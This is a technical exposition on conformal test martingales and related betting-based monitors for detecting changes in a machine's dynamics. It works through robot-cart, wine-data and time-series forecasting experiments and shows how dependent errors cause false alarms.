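The comparison comes from a preprint, and the researchers have not yet released their code. They also adapted the rival monitors themselves, because neither the score-based monitor nor the test by Fields and colleagues can handle uncertainty sets in its original form. In the grid worlds, they chose both the fault and the features, and coordinates are the obvious feature for detecting a wind. An engineer who doesn't know what will go wrong has to guess which features to use, so the 5.0% for the mixture without coordinates probably better indicates what to expect on chains like those in the benchmark. Every fault was present from the first step, and a sceptic who had already lost wealth betting against a correct model would need longer to detect a fault that began later.

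These bets require finite sets of states and actions. The cart's position is continuous, so an engineer would have to divide the track into cells before using them, and coarse cells hide small errors. Monitors for continuous predictions can work with p-values from the model's own predictive distribution. The number of possible next states limits the speed. With up to 125 of them, the mixture took 6.5 milliseconds per step on one processor core, well within the cart's 50 milliseconds per step.

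The monitor's usefulness depends mostly on the width of the uncertainty sets. If they are too narrow, the monitor will eventually raise a correct but pointless alarm, as it does for an exact table. Sets that are too wide prevent it from detecting even considerable changes in the dynamics. In the line world, a success rate that falls from 0.85 to 0.65 stays within the interval, but a route that requires ten successful moves in a row then succeeds about once in 74 attempts instead of once in five.

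## Testing whether prediction errors still look alike

The bets in the windy grid world required an allowed range for every transition probability, and the bets on the cart required a noise distribution. An engineer who can justify neither can still test whether the latest prediction errors look like the earlier ones. The null hypothesis is then that the errors are exchangeable, and a *conformal test martingale* bets against it. This method works with continuous states and with any prediction algorithm, including one that outputs no probabilities. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) uses such martingales to decide when to retrain a model.

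### From errors to p-values

The engineer first chooses a function that turns each observation into a nonconformity score. For the cart, the score could be the signed prediction error, so that large positive errors count as unusual. She has to use the same function for every score she compares. If she kept retraining the model on incoming data, the errors could shrink over time even though the cart had not changed. Volkhonskiy, Burnaev and colleagues (2017) avoid this in *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* by fixing the training set before monitoring starts. The alternative, recomputing every score after each new observation, takes far more computation.

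The monitor then ranks the newest score among all n scores so far, itself included:

p = (number of scores above the newest + θ × number of scores equal to it) / n.

The newest score always equals itself, so the second count is at least 1. The monitor draws θ afresh at every step, uniformly between 0 and 1. The result is the conformal p-value, and a small one means that the newest score is unusually large. (Vovk and colleagues count the scores below the newest instead, which makes no difference to a sceptic who bets in both directions.)

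Applied to the first five errors of the cart, with some arbitrary values of θ, the formula gives:

| Step | Error (mm) | Earlier errors above it | Possible p-values | θ | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.8 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 2 | −0.6 | 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| 3 | +2.8 | 0 | 0 to 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| 4 | +1.2 | 2 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| 5 | +2.2 | 1 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.35 |

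If the scores are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. When there are no ties, all n! orderings of the first n scores are equally likely. The kth score can have any of k ranks among the first k scores, so there are n! possible sequences of ranks, and each corresponds to exactly one ordering. The sequences are therefore equally likely, which makes the ranks independent and each rank uniform over its possible values. The random θ spreads the nth rank evenly over an interval of width 1/n, which makes the p-value uniform. It also breaks ties fairly.

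The argument holds whatever the shape or spread of the errors, so the engineer doesn't need to know either. But it requires every order of the scores to be equally likely, and the correlated errors of a slightly wrong model violate this even when the cart is healthy.

Early p-values contain little information. At step 3, even an enormous error can get a p-value of 0.33. Monitors therefore usually start with a *calibration set* of scores from when the system was working normally. After 1,000 calibration scores, an error larger than all of them gets a p-value below 0.001.

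### Betting functions

The sceptic now bets on p-values instead of errors. Before each step, she chooses a *betting function* f, which must be nonnegative and average 1 over the interval from 0 to 1. When the p-value p arrives, she multiplies her wealth by f(p). Under exchangeability, p is uniform regardless of the earlier p-values, so the expected value of f(p) is 1. Her wealth is therefore a test martingale, and Ville's inequality bounds the probability of a false alarm.

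A simple choice is the power bet f(p) = εp^(ε−1), with ε between 0 and 1. For ε = 0.5, each p-value multiplies the bettor's wealth by 0.5/√p, so a p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5, 0.25 leaves it unchanged and 1 halves it. Three p-values of 0.01 in a row turn one dollar into 125, which is enough for an alarm at a false-alarm probability of 1%.

The same bet on the five p-values in the table leaves the rank-based sceptic with 0.28. The sceptic who knew the noise distribution made 3.40 from the same errors, because she could tell that four positive errors out of five were too many for a mean of zero. The rank-based sceptic can only compare each error with the others, which are also mostly positive.

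The power bet is expensive on a healthy stream. The average log-factor is log 0.5 + 0.5 ≈ −0.19, so wealth typically falls by 18% per step and is down to four billionths after 100 steps. Values of ε closer to 1 lose less but also gain less from small p-values. A sceptic who doesn't know which ε to choose can spread her dollar evenly over all of them, in either of two ways. If she redistributes her money before every step, her factor is

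∫ εp^(ε−1) dε = (1 − p + p log p) / (p log² p),

which is about 4.45 at p = 0.01. Three such p-values give her 88 dollars. Volkhonskiy and colleagues trace this bet to the first work on the subject, from 2003. If she instead divides the money once and lets each share grow on its own, the same three p-values give her 165.

Vovk and colleagues use a more cautious strategy, the *Simple Jumper*. It splits a dollar equally among three accounts, whose factors are 1 + ε(p − 0.5) with ε = −1, 0 and 1. The first account gains from small p-values, the second doesn't bet, and the third gains from large ones. Before each bet, the sceptic pools 1% of every account and divides the pool equally among the three. This keeps money in every account, so she can still profit if the p-values shift from small to large or back. On simulated healthy streams, her wealth fell by only about 0.4% per step. But no step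 can multiply it by more than 1.5, and it needs at least 15 steps to reach 100, even if every p-value is zero. This caution helps when a sensor glitches. A single p-value of 0.0001 multiplies the power bettor's wealth by 50, which sets off an alarm at the 5% level if she had a dollar before the bet, but it multiplies the Simple Jumper's wealth by at most 1.5.

The Simple Jumper profits only if the average p-value moves away from one half. Suppose the cart's noise doubles while its errors still average zero. Signed errors become more extreme in both directions, so p-values pile up near 0 and near 1, and their average stays at one half. Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Betting on Moments*, replaces the straight line by Legendre polynomials, a standard family of curves in which the Simple Jumper's line is the first member. The second gives the factor

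1 + ε(6p² − 6p + 1).

With ε = 0.5, the quadratic version multiplies its wealth by 1.5 when a p-value is at either end of the interval and by 0.75 when it is in the middle. On simulated p-values that clustered symmetrically at both ends, its wealth grew exponentially while the Simple Jumper's shrank.

A sceptic can combine several polynomials by multiplying their factors, but she then needs an account for every combination of stakes. Three polynomials with five possible stakes each require 125 accounts. An approximation that adapts each polynomial separately needs only 15 and did almost as well in the tests. Hallberg Szabadváry also averages over five redistribution rates, from 0.01% to 100% per step. At 100%, the accounts are equal before every bet, so their gains and losses cancel and the wealth stays at 1. The average therefore never falls below one fifth, which limits how much wealth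 must be regained if a fault appears only after a long healthy period.

### White wine followed by red

Vovk and colleagues tested their method on a public dataset of 4,898 white and 1,599 red wines, each with chemical measurements and a quality score. A model trained on white wines predicts the quality of red wines poorly. In Hallberg Szabadváry's later rerun, the typical error of a Random Forest (an average of many decision trees) rose from 0.49 to 0.81 points.

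In their 2021 experiment, Vovk and colleagues held back 1,599 randomly chosen white wines and divided the other 3,299 into three parts. For each part in turn, they trained a model on the other two, then ran the Simple Jumper on the scores of the remaining part, followed by those of 1,599 test wines. Wealth kept falling when the test wines were the held-back whites. When they were red, wealth in all three runs began to climb soon after the switch and reached about 10⁷⁰ with Random Forest and the signed error as the score. An engineer could retrain as soon as one of the three runs reaches a wealth of 100. If the data haven't changed, each run has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, so the chance of ever having a false alarm is at most 3%.

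A second study measured the delay in 1,000 simulations, each with 1,000 white wines for training, 1,000 for calibration and 1,000 red wines for the test. The table gives the median number of red wines before the wealth reached 100.

| Prediction algorithm | Score: signed error | Score: absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 55 | 88 |
| Random Forest | 70 | 222 |
| Nearest neighbour | 92 | 192 |
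| Support vector regression | 156 | 720 |

With support vector regression and the absolute error, at least a quarter of the runs ended without an alarm. Of the four algorithms, the neural network lost the most accuracy in the switch to red wines and also raised alarms the fastest.

The choice between signed and absolute errors matters as much as the choice of algorithm. If the cart's standardised errors averaged 0 during a long calibration and now average 0.5, the p-values of the signed errors average 0.36. Those of the absolute errors average 0.46, because the shift moves many negative errors closer to zero, which partly offsets the larger positive ones. A bet on small p-values therefore has much less to gain with absolute errors. When the noise level changes instead, absolute errors work better, at least with the Simple Jumper.

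The fastest score, with a median delay of 29, was the distance from a wine's chemical measurements to the nearest wine in the training set. Because it ignores the wine's quality, it shows that the inputs have changed but not whether the predictions have become worse. A model that still predicts well on new inputs would not need retraining, so Vovk and colleagues see it as an advantage that error-based scores do not react in such cases.

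In some runs, wealth stopped growing because the red wines had joined the scores used for comparison, so new red wines no longer looked unusual. Vovk (2021), in *Conformal testing in a binary model situation*, studies a simpler case, a stream of zeros and ones in which the probability of a one jumps from 0.1 to 0.4 after 5,000 steps. The best bet gains about 0.31 in log-wealth per step just after the jump. After another 5,000 steps, a quarter of all observations are ones, and the gain is down to 0.05. A change that the monitor doesn't detect early therefore becomes harder to detect.

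The wine data are an easy test for the method because the change is abrupt and complete, and because Vovk and colleagues shuffled the wines within each colour, so the order carried no other information. In practice, they recommend adding new observations in shuffled batches to avoid breaking exchangeability for irrelevant reasons. A controller that did this would have to wait for each batch to fill before checking the scores.

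In Hallberg Szabadváry's rerun with a nearest-neighbour score, the Simple Jumper reached 10³⁹ when white wines followed red ones and the order within each colour was shuffled. With the same wines in the dataset's original order, it reached 10⁵⁶. The additional factor of 10¹⁷ comes from the order within the colours, not from the switch between them.

In a repeat of the retraining experiment, the Legendre bets helped modestly. Combining the first two polynomials reduced the median delay from 86 to 83 wines at a threshold of 100, and from 165 to 141 at a threshold of one million.

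### Why the sceptic may see only p-values

The sceptic chooses her bets knowing only the earlier p-values. If she could also see the errors, she could no longer make any money.

Suppose each step of a robot either succeeds or slips, and the sceptic knows the whole record so far. Her next bet multiplies her wealth by a if the robot slips and by b if it succeeds. The null hypothesis allows independent steps with any slip probability q, so the bet is fair only if

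qa + (1 − q)b ≤ 1 for every q between 0 and 1.

This requires a ≤ 1 when q is close to 1 and b ≤ 1 when q is close to 0, so she can never gain money.

*Testing exchangeability* (Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues, 2021) proves that, for binary sequences with the full data as the information set, the only test martingale under exchangeability is the constant 1, and no test supermartingale can increase. The proof relies on the switches that define fork-convexity. Switching to a different slip probability before every step can produce any probability law on binary sequences. A bet that is fair for every constant slip probability is therefore fair for every possible law, and so has no power against any of them.

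Conformal tests avoid the problem by letting the sceptic see only the past p-values, not the raw record. Given only those, the next p-value is uniform under every exchangeable distribution, so she bets against a single known distribution and can have a factor above 1 for some p-values and below 1 for others. If she also knew the raw record, the distribution of the next p-value would depend on the unknown slip probability, and the argument above would apply again.

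This restriction reduces power only slightly in Vovk's binary example. His benchmark is the likelihood ratio between the true distribution and the constant probability that fits the data best, which ends at about 10²⁵⁹. The best conformal test martingale, designed with full knowledge of the change, reaches 10²⁵⁶. One designed without knowing the size or time of the change reaches 10¹⁹⁵, so most of the loss comes from not knowing the change in advance.

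The restriction also limits when one can stop and read the wealth. Expected wealth at stopping is guaranteed to be at most 1 only if the stopping rule uses just the p-values. In *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations*, Choe and Ramdas (2024) simulated independent binary data with a 30% chance of a one and stopped each run after five zeros in a row. The data contained no change to detect, yet the average wealth of a conformal test martingale at stopping was 1.39, because the rule stopped each run just after a streak that favored the bet.

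The engineer can still trust an alarm at 1/α, because Ville's inequality holds whatever else she watches and whatever her reason for stopping. But if she looks at the errors to decide when to stop, she can't treat the wealth at that moment as an e-value. For example, if she stops the cart after five positive errors in a row and the wealth is 12, she can't claim the usual guarantee after averaging the 12 with another monitor's wealth or using it as starting capital for the next run. Even two conformal test martingales on the same data can rely on different information, because each draws its own values of θ, so their average need not be a test martingale. The retraining rule for the wine data avoids this problem by adding up the three false-alarm probabilities.

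Choe and Ramdas show how to correct the wealth, though the correction weakens the evidence. The engineer takes the highest wealth so far and uses its reciprocal as a p-value, which is valid at any time by Ville's inequality. She then applies a betting function to this p-value, such as the mixture of power bets. A peak of 100 gives a p-value of 0.01 and hence an e-value of 4.45. To claim an e-value of 20, she needs a peak of about 950. Choe and Ramdas also prove that, in a formal sense, any correction that works for arbitrary e-processes must use a conversion of this kind.

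Another solution is to give up martingales. To detect dependence between neighbouring observations in binary data, Ramdas and colleagues construct an e-process by dividing the likelihood under an average of many Markov models by the highest likelihood that any constant probability could give. This highest likelihood is at least as large as the likelihood under the true constant probability, so the ratio never exceeds a test martingale for that probability. It is therefore an e-value even at times chosen from the raw data. In the simulation with five zeros, it averaged 0.25.

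### A large change that leaves the p-values uniform

Exchangeable scores give uniform p-values, but uniform p-values don't imply that the observations are exchangeable. *Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) constructs a very large change that no conformal test martingale using a particular score can detect, whatever its betting strategy.

Each observation is a pair, x and y. At first, both are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. The best prediction of y is then x/2, and the error y − x/2 has variance 0.75. The score is the density of y given x, which is high when y is close to x/2 and low when y is far from it. This score seems an excellent choice because it uses perfect knowledge of the original distribution and gives the tightest prediction intervals.

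Now the means jump to 20 for x and 10 for y, while the variances and the correlation stay the same. The best prediction of y becomes

10 + (x − 20)/2 = x/2,

exactly as before. The errors keep their distribution, and so do the scores, so the p-values stay independent and uniform. The same happens whenever the mean of y moves by half as much as the mean of x. In a simulation with 10,000 observations before the jump and 10,000 after it, the two groups of points were completely separate, but the wealth of the Simple Jumper only declined. When the means moved to 2 and 2 instead, a much smaller change that does affect the errors, the wealth ended above 10²⁵⁵.

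This blindness can be welcome in a dynamics monitor. If x is the cart's speed and y its speed one step later, the first jump means that the cart has started to drive much faster and the model still predicts correctly. Prediction intervals built from the scores also keep their coverage and their width. (Weighted p-values are another way to discount a change in the states.)

Other scores fail to detect changes that do matter. Suppose the cart's errors averaged +1 mm during calibration because the track sloped slightly, and now average −1 mm because it slopes the other way. The absolute errors have the same distribution as before, so a monitor that uses them will not detect the change. But a controller that has learned to correct for +1 mm will now be off by 2 mm on average. A monitor that uses the signed error will detect the change quickly, because the mean has moved by a full standard deviation.

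To detect the jump to 20 and 10, the score has to depend on the position of the pair as well as on the error. Hallberg Szabadváry suggests the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far an observation lies from the old mean, adjusted for the spread and correlation of the data. By this measure, the new mean is 20 units away, compared with 2.3 for the smaller jump that the original score detected. A weighted average of the two scores also detects the large jump. If the engineer knows what kind of change to expect, the best score in theory is the ratio of the new density to the old one. Which scores have blind spots, and where, is an open question, and an adversary who knows the score might be able to choose a change that it misses.

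The engineer can also run separate monitors for the signed error and the Mahalanobis distance. To keep the overall false-alarm probability at 5%, she raises both thresholds from 20 to 40, which lengthens the wait for an alarm by about a quarter if wealth grows steadily. An alarm from the distance monitor alone suggests the cart has entered unfamiliar states, whereas an alarm from the error monitor means the prediction errors have changed.

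## A monitor that raised alarms on every real forecasting stream

A conformal test martingale keeps its false-alarm bound only if the scores it ranks are exchangeable. The wine experiments met this condition because Vovk and colleagues shuffled the wines, but a controller's errors arrive in the order the machine produces them. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) measured how much this matters by attaching a conformal monitor to forecasting models that correct themselves as data arrive. They fixed the design before the first run.

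### The forecaster, the adapter and the monitor

The forecasts come from three large pretrained models, TiRex, Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5, which take the recent values of a series and predict the next 96. Their weights stay frozen. A small *adapter* corrects each prediction with its own slope and intercept, multiplying by the first and adding the second, and updates these 192 numbers after every step. The adapter is a *Kalman filter*, an algorithm that tracks how uncertain its estimates are and revises the more uncertain ones more. It also learns its settings from the stream, including how noisy the observations are.

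The *innovation* e is the vector of differences between the 96 observed values and the corrected forecast. The filter supplies a covariance matrix S that describes how large the innovation should be, and the nonconformity score is

s = eᵀS⁻¹e.

In this filter S is diagonal, so the score is the sum of 96 squared errors, each divided by its expected variance. If the filter describes the data correctly, the score averages 96.

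The monitor ranks each new score among the last 250 to get a conformal p-value. The sceptic splits her dollar once, equally among 19 power bets with ε from 0.05 to 0.95. When her wealth reaches 20, the monitor raises an alarm and her wealth returns to 1.

An alarm also adjusts the adapter to help it relearn quickly after a real change. The alarm inflates the filter's uncertainty about the slopes and intercepts, multiplies the drift the filter expects in them by ten (a boost that fades over 50 steps), and changes how fast the filter forgets old data. A separate check clips or skips isolated spikes in the data.

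### Quiet on synthetic scores, never quiet on real ones

No theorem covers this exact monitor, because the sliding window and the return to a wealth of 1 differ from the classical construction. Han and Qu therefore ran the same code on independent synthetic scores, which are exchangeable. They also ran the complete pipeline on synthetic data with a fixed, smooth pattern and independent noise, and on five public datasets covering transformer temperatures, weather, electricity use and road traffic.

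| Source of the scores | Runs with at least one alarm | Expected at most, if the scores were exchangeable |
|---|---|---|
| Independent synthetic scores, no adapter | 0 or 1 of 60, depending on the setting | 3 |
| Drift-free synthetic data, scores from the adapting pipeline | 60 of 60 | 3 |
| Real streams | 135 of 135 | about 7 |

The real streams were 12,922 to 52,117 steps long. The first alarm came after a median of 460 steps, and the monitor raised between 18 and 1,340 alarms per run.

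The 135 runs combine five streams with three forecasting models, three random seeds and three versions of the monitored learner, so many of them share the same data and are not independent evidence. Some of the alarms may also have been correct. Han and Qu call the streams clean because nobody had corrupted them, but weather and electricity demand do change over months. The synthetic pipeline gives clearer evidence of false alarms, because its data did not drift. It still raised 33 to 42 alarms per run, the first within 67 steps.

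### How a stationary stream makes a sceptic rich

Suppose a crude model always predicts that the cart travels at its usual speed. The error is the cart's deviation from that speed. At each step the deviation keeps 90% of its value and gains a little new noise, so its standard deviation stays at 1. This stream of errors is *stationary*, meaning its statistical behaviour never changes.

After a long calibration, the p-value of the signed error is below one half whenever the error is above the median, which happens half the time. But an error above the median precedes another one in 86% of cases. A sceptic who has noticed this can bet that the next p-value will fall in the same half as the last, at a payoff of 1.5 if it does and 0.5 if it doesn't. The bet is fair for independent uniform p-values. On this stream its growth rate is

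0.86 log 1.5 + 0.14 log 0.5 ≈ 0.25,

so her wealth reaches 20 after about 12 steps. With Gaussian errors whose neighbours have a correlation of only 0.3, the best bet of this kind needs about 160 steps, or eight seconds on the cart.

Each p-value in the example is uniform by itself, but the p-values are not independent. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the advantage of conformal ranking is that a monitor can compare every new score with the same old ones without a penalty for reusing them. The monitor loses this advantage when the scores are dependent.

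Han and Qu's mixture of power bets gains wealth when small p-values come in runs, although it doesn't predict the next p-value from the last one. Five p-values of 0.05 in a row take its wealth from 1 to about 36, and five independent p-values would all be that small only three times in ten million. On a dependent stream, one long run of high scores can be enough to raise an alarm. The wealth then resets to 1 while the scores are still high, so the next alarm can follow within a few steps.

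Errors can also be uncorrelated but not exchangeable, as when the cart's noise grew with its speed. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) describes the same problem in streams with volatility clusters, where calm and turbulent periods alternate.

### Where the dependence came from

In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) tested variants of the pipeline to find the cause of the alarms. Qu is also a co-author, so this is not an independent replication. In the drift-free simulation, the cause was the filter's estimate of the observation noise. The eleven variants that kept updating this estimate after the standard warm-up each raised alarms in all 60 runs, while the eight that held it fixed each raised alarms in only 1 to 3 of 60.

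The fixed estimate was three times the true variance, and the scores averaged 30 instead of 96. This did no harm, because every score was too small in the same way and the ranks stayed valid. When the filter kept learning, its estimate fell towards the true variance and the scores rose. Each new score then exceeded most of those in the window, which made the improvement look like a fault. Extending the warm-up from 500 to 2,000 steps let the estimate settle before monitoring began and reduced the count to 0 of 60.

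This explanation does not apply to the real streams, where the monitor raised alarms in all 45 runs even with the noise estimate held fixed. One cause there is that the forecasts overlap. Each forecast covers the next 96 values, so forecasts made one step apart share 95 of them. Suppose the forecasts are exactly right and the noise at each time is independent. The first score then adds up the squared noise at times 1 to 96, and the second at times 2 to 97. These two scores share 95 terms and have a correlation of 95/96. The first and 97th scores share no terms and are independent, so the scores are not exchangeable.

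Han and colleagues used synthetic data and a perfect scorer to test the effect of this overlap. Wealth reached 20 in 2 or 3 of 60 runs when each forecast received fresh noise, and in 58 or 59 with the overlapping labels. The test used the classical construction, in which the reference set keeps growing and wealth never returns to 1, so the excess doesn't come from the shortcuts in the deployed monitor.

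A robot's dynamics monitor normally checks one-step-ahead predictions, which don't overlap, so the most relevant results are those for the first of the 96 predictions alone. With the adapter running, the classical martingale still reached 20 in 27 of 45 runs, which were all the runs on three of the five streams. Without an adapter, the correlations between the frozen models' neighbouring one-step errors were only −0.13 to 0.31, but all 45 runs reached 20 when the errors were scaled by their size in the training data. Scaling by the size of the last 250 errors instead cut the count to 12, so slow changes in error size probably caused most of these alarms.

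Both papers are preprints, and neither studies a robot or any other controlled machine. They test one adapter in detail, on five fixed recordings. A robot's one-step errors could be closer to independent than the errors in a weather forecast, or less independent if the controller keeps returning to states where the model predicts poorly.

### Changing the detector

A stricter threshold doesn't help much. Han and colleagues replayed 90 runs on saved scores and lowered the false-alarm level from 5% to one in 100 million, but the deployed monitor still raised an alarm in every run. Han and Qu also replayed the p-values through e-detectors, which control the average run length. These raised alarms in all 135 runs at every threshold up to 100,000. At a threshold of 10,000, one type of e-detector raised a median of 320 alarms per run, while a rough calculation for a healthy stream gives between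 one and five.

WATCH, a conformal monitor that reweights its reference scores when the inputs change, did no better. Its wealth reached 20 in all 180 runs that Han and colleagues replayed, at a median of step 25. In 141 of those runs it reached 20 before reweighting began, but it kept growing after that. On three of the five streams, the old and new inputs differed so much that reweighting left the equivalent of about one reference score. Han and colleagues themselves chose the input summaries and the trigger for reweighting, so another configuration might do better. But reweighting only corrects for a change in the inputs, and most of the trouble here came from dependence between the errors.

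Keeping only every 96th score removes the overlap. This restores the guarantee for the perfect scorer on synthetic data, because the remaining scores share no noise. On the real streams, it reduced the number of runs with alarms from all 45 to 10 or 11. It also made the monitor very slow, with a median of about 1,500 steps to raise an alarm after a large, lasting shift that Han and colleagues added to the data, and more than 8,000 after a smaller one.

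### When the alarm does the damage

Even without a monitor, the adapter's corrections briefly went badly wrong near step 18,536 of the weather stream. In the period before this event, errors were already high and the monitor raised an alarm every five to ten steps, so each alarm restarted the response before the previous response had faded. With the monitor, the squared error of the corrected TimesFM forecast reached 115,500 at the event, compared with 9,800 without it. Its average over the whole stream rose from 0.36 to between 2.6 and 3.1. With the other two forecasting models, the error grew so large that a safety limit stopped all six runs.

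Han and Qu traced the failure to the step that inflates the filter's uncertainty. That step alone reproduced the failure, while the tenfold boost alone did not. The failure also depended on an unrealistic feature of the main experiments, which gave the adapter all 96 future values immediately after each forecast. When these values arrived 96 steps later, as they would in practice, no run hit the safety limit, but the average error was still higher with the monitor than without it.

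The response didn't help with real changes either. On synthetic data with abrupt breaks, the adapter recovered after an average of 95 to 128 steps without the monitor and 128 to 155 steps with it. The adapter's final error was also about four times as large with the monitor.

Adaptation can also make a change harder to detect from the model's errors. Han and colleagues shifted the data permanently partway through each run. The adapter adjusted to the shift within 96 steps, so its errors stopped looking unusual, while the frozen forecast's errors stayed at 14 to 17 times their earlier level. An e-detector on the frozen model's errors raised an alarm within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs, and in none of the 45 unshifted copies over the same period. It raised no alarms on the adapter's errors. A controller that keeps updating its dynamics model could also run a frozen copy and monitor that copy's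 errors, but the detector would still have no guarantee because those errors are dependent.

### Testing the monitor on data without faults

Han and Qu recommend a *null-calibration control*, which means running the deployed code on data in which nothing changes, for as long as it will run in practice. Their results show why one such control is not enough. The monitor passed on independent synthetic scores, which test only the code. The learner's effect appeared when they ran simulated data through the whole pipeline, and the dependence in the forecasting errors appeared only on real recordings.

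Shuffling the errors helps separate the possible causes of an alarm. An engineer can record the errors of a fixed model on a healthy cart and run the monitor on them twice, once in random order and once in the original order. If it raises an alarm only in the original order, the order carries information, and the conformal guarantee doesn't apply to the live stream.

Han and colleagues tried a version of this with the adapter still learning. After they shuffled the forecast errors over the whole run, the classical martingale reached 20 in 5 to 8 of the 45 runs, down from all 45. If the errors were exchangeable, at most about 2 runs would be expected to reach it. These crossings all came within the first few hundred steps.

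Sixty runs are few for such a test. If the true false-alarm probability were exactly 5%, all sixty would finish without an alarm about one time in twenty. A monitor that raises few false alarms may also be unable to detect real faults. In one replay, a single power bet with ε = 0.1 reached 20 in only 5 of 90 runs, close to the nominal rate. But partway through the recordings its log-wealth was more than 10,000 below the threshold, so a real fault could not have triggered an alarm in any reasonable time. The control therefore also needs a test in which the engineer adds a known fault and measures the delay before the alarm.

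A standard test for autocorrelation is not a reliable way to predict false alarms from this monitor, because it also detects dependence too weak to matter. In the drift-free simulation with the noise estimate started at its true value, the Ljung–Box test found dependence between the p-values in 58 of 60 runs, but the monitor raised an alarm in only 2.

### P-values from the model's own predictions

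An engineer whose dynamics model predicts a full probability distribution can avoid ranks altogether. Let H be everything known just before the next state arrives, including the past states, the past actions and the current action. The model's *predictive distribution function* F(y | H) is the probability it gives to a next state of at most y. Once the next state Y arrives, the monitor computes

U = F(Y | H).

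For example, U = 0.9 means that the model gave a probability of 90% to values no higher than the one that occurred.

If the model is right, U is uniform between 0 and 1. To see this, take any number u between 0 and 1 and assume that F has no jumps. There is then a largest value q with F(q | H) = u, and U is at most u exactly when Y is at most q. Therefore

P(U ≤ u | H) = P(Y ≤ q | H) = F(q | H) = u.

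The second equality is the only one that uses the assumption that the model is right.

The answer is u whatever the history H contains, so U is independent of the history. The earlier values U₁, …, Uₙ₋₁ are functions of that history, so the new value Uₙ is independent of all of them. Applying this at every step gives

P(U₁ ≤ u₁, …, Uₙ ≤ uₙ) = u₁ × … × uₙ.

The states may depend on each other to any degree, and the controller may choose its actions in response to them, all of which is part of H.

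In the cart-speed example, a better model predicts that the next deviation is Gaussian, with a mean 90% of the current one and a standard deviation of 0.44. Here are five steps of a healthy cart that happens to be going fast, starting from a deviation of 1.30. The last column gives 1 − U, which is also uniform. Like the rank-based p-value, it is small when the cart is unexpectedly fast.

| Step | Deviation from usual speed | p-value from ranks | p-value from the model |
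|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 1.66 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 0.11 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 1.30 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

Starting from $1, the power bet with ε = 0.5 ends with $18 on the ranks and $0.48 on the model's p-values. The results differ because the cart is fast throughout, but each speed is unsurprising given the previous one.

The sceptic can also look at every state and action before she bets, because the next value is uniform given the whole history, whereas with conformal p-values she could see only the earlier p-values. If she suspects that the model fails at high speed, she can bet only when the cart is moving fast.

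A model may supply simulated next states instead of a formula. The monitor then draws a new set of them at each step, say 99, and ranks the real next state among them. As before, it uses a random number to spread each rank over an interval. If the model is right, the real and simulated states are independent draws from the same distribution given H, so the result is exactly uniform. A similar random number handles models where F has jumps, such as those for a grid world.

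### States with several coordinates

A state usually has several coordinates, such as the cart's position and speed. Computing U separately for each would give uniform but dependent values. A cart that has gone further than predicted is probably also moving faster than predicted, so multiplying bets on both coordinates would count the same evidence twice.

The monitor should instead treat each coordinate as part of the history for the next:

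U₁ = F(Y₁ | H), U₂ = F(Y₂ | H, Y₁), U₃ = F(Y₃ | H, Y₁, Y₂),

and so on. The proof above applies to every coordinate in turn, so a state with d coordinates yields d independent uniform values per step.

Suppose the model's errors in position and speed both have standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and both errors are +1.5. The position error gives U₁ = 0.93. Given that position error, the speed error has a conditional mean of 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.6 under the model. The observed speed error is half a standard deviation above this mean, so U₂ = 0.69. Any fixed order of the coordinates is valid, but the order affects which faults are easy to detect.

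### The price of an exact null hypothesis

The null hypothesis is that the model is exactly right, including its noise and the relations between coordinates. Betting on U is equivalent to the bets on the cart in the first example. If p(y) is the model's density, using a betting function f means betting that the true density is f(F(y)) × p(y), and the payoff is the ratio of that density to p(y). The test therefore has the same weakness as a test of a single learned transition table: it eventually rejects every model fitted to data.

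For the cart, this can happen quickly. If the model states a noise level of 2 mm but the true level is 2.1 mm, a sceptic who knows the true level needs about 1,200 steps, or one minute. If the true level is 2.02 mm, she needs about 25 minutes.

The filter in the forecasting experiments was much further off. Under its own distribution, one score in a thousand should exceed 144.6. In the version with only the spike check, Han and colleagues found that a median of 34% did so on the real streams. A sceptic who knew this share would raise an alarm after about two steps. In the simulation, the rank-based monitor raised no alarm when the noise estimate was three times too large. A monitor using the filter's own distribution would have rejected that estimate at once, because a score of 30 or lower has a probability below one in a billion when the average should be 96.

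An engineer can build in some tolerance by overstating the noise, say at 2.5 mm instead of 2 mm, much as uncertainty sets add tolerance for transition probabilities. The p-value is then the probability that the overstated noise would produce an error at least as large as the observed one, in either direction. She uses only betting functions that fall as p rises. If, given any history, large errors are no more common than they would be under the overstated noise, small p-values are no more common than under a uniform distribution. Each bet then has an expected payoff of at most 1, so the false-alarm bound holds.

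The tolerance can also hide faults. Suppose the track tilts and the cart's errors average +1 mm with a standard deviation of 2 mm. Errors above any given size are still rarer than 2.5 mm noise would make them, so no bet of this kind can profit from the tilt in the long run.

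## Changed dynamics or different states

Prediction errors can start to grow for two reasons. The *transition law*, which determines how the next state follows from the current state and action, may have changed, for instance because a tyre has worn down. Or the law may be the same, but the controller now spends more time in states where the model was always poor. A worn tyre calls for a repair or a new model, whereas unfamiliar states call for more training data from those states. Statisticians call a change in the law a *concept shift* and a change in the inputs alone, here the state and action, a *covariate shift*.

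Suppose the cart's model makes a large error on 5% of transitions at low speed and on 30% at high speed. During calibration, the cart drives fast 20% of the time, so the overall rate of large errors is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.10. Then a new delivery schedule raises the share of fast driving to 80%. The rate becomes 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.25, although the cart and its track have not changed.

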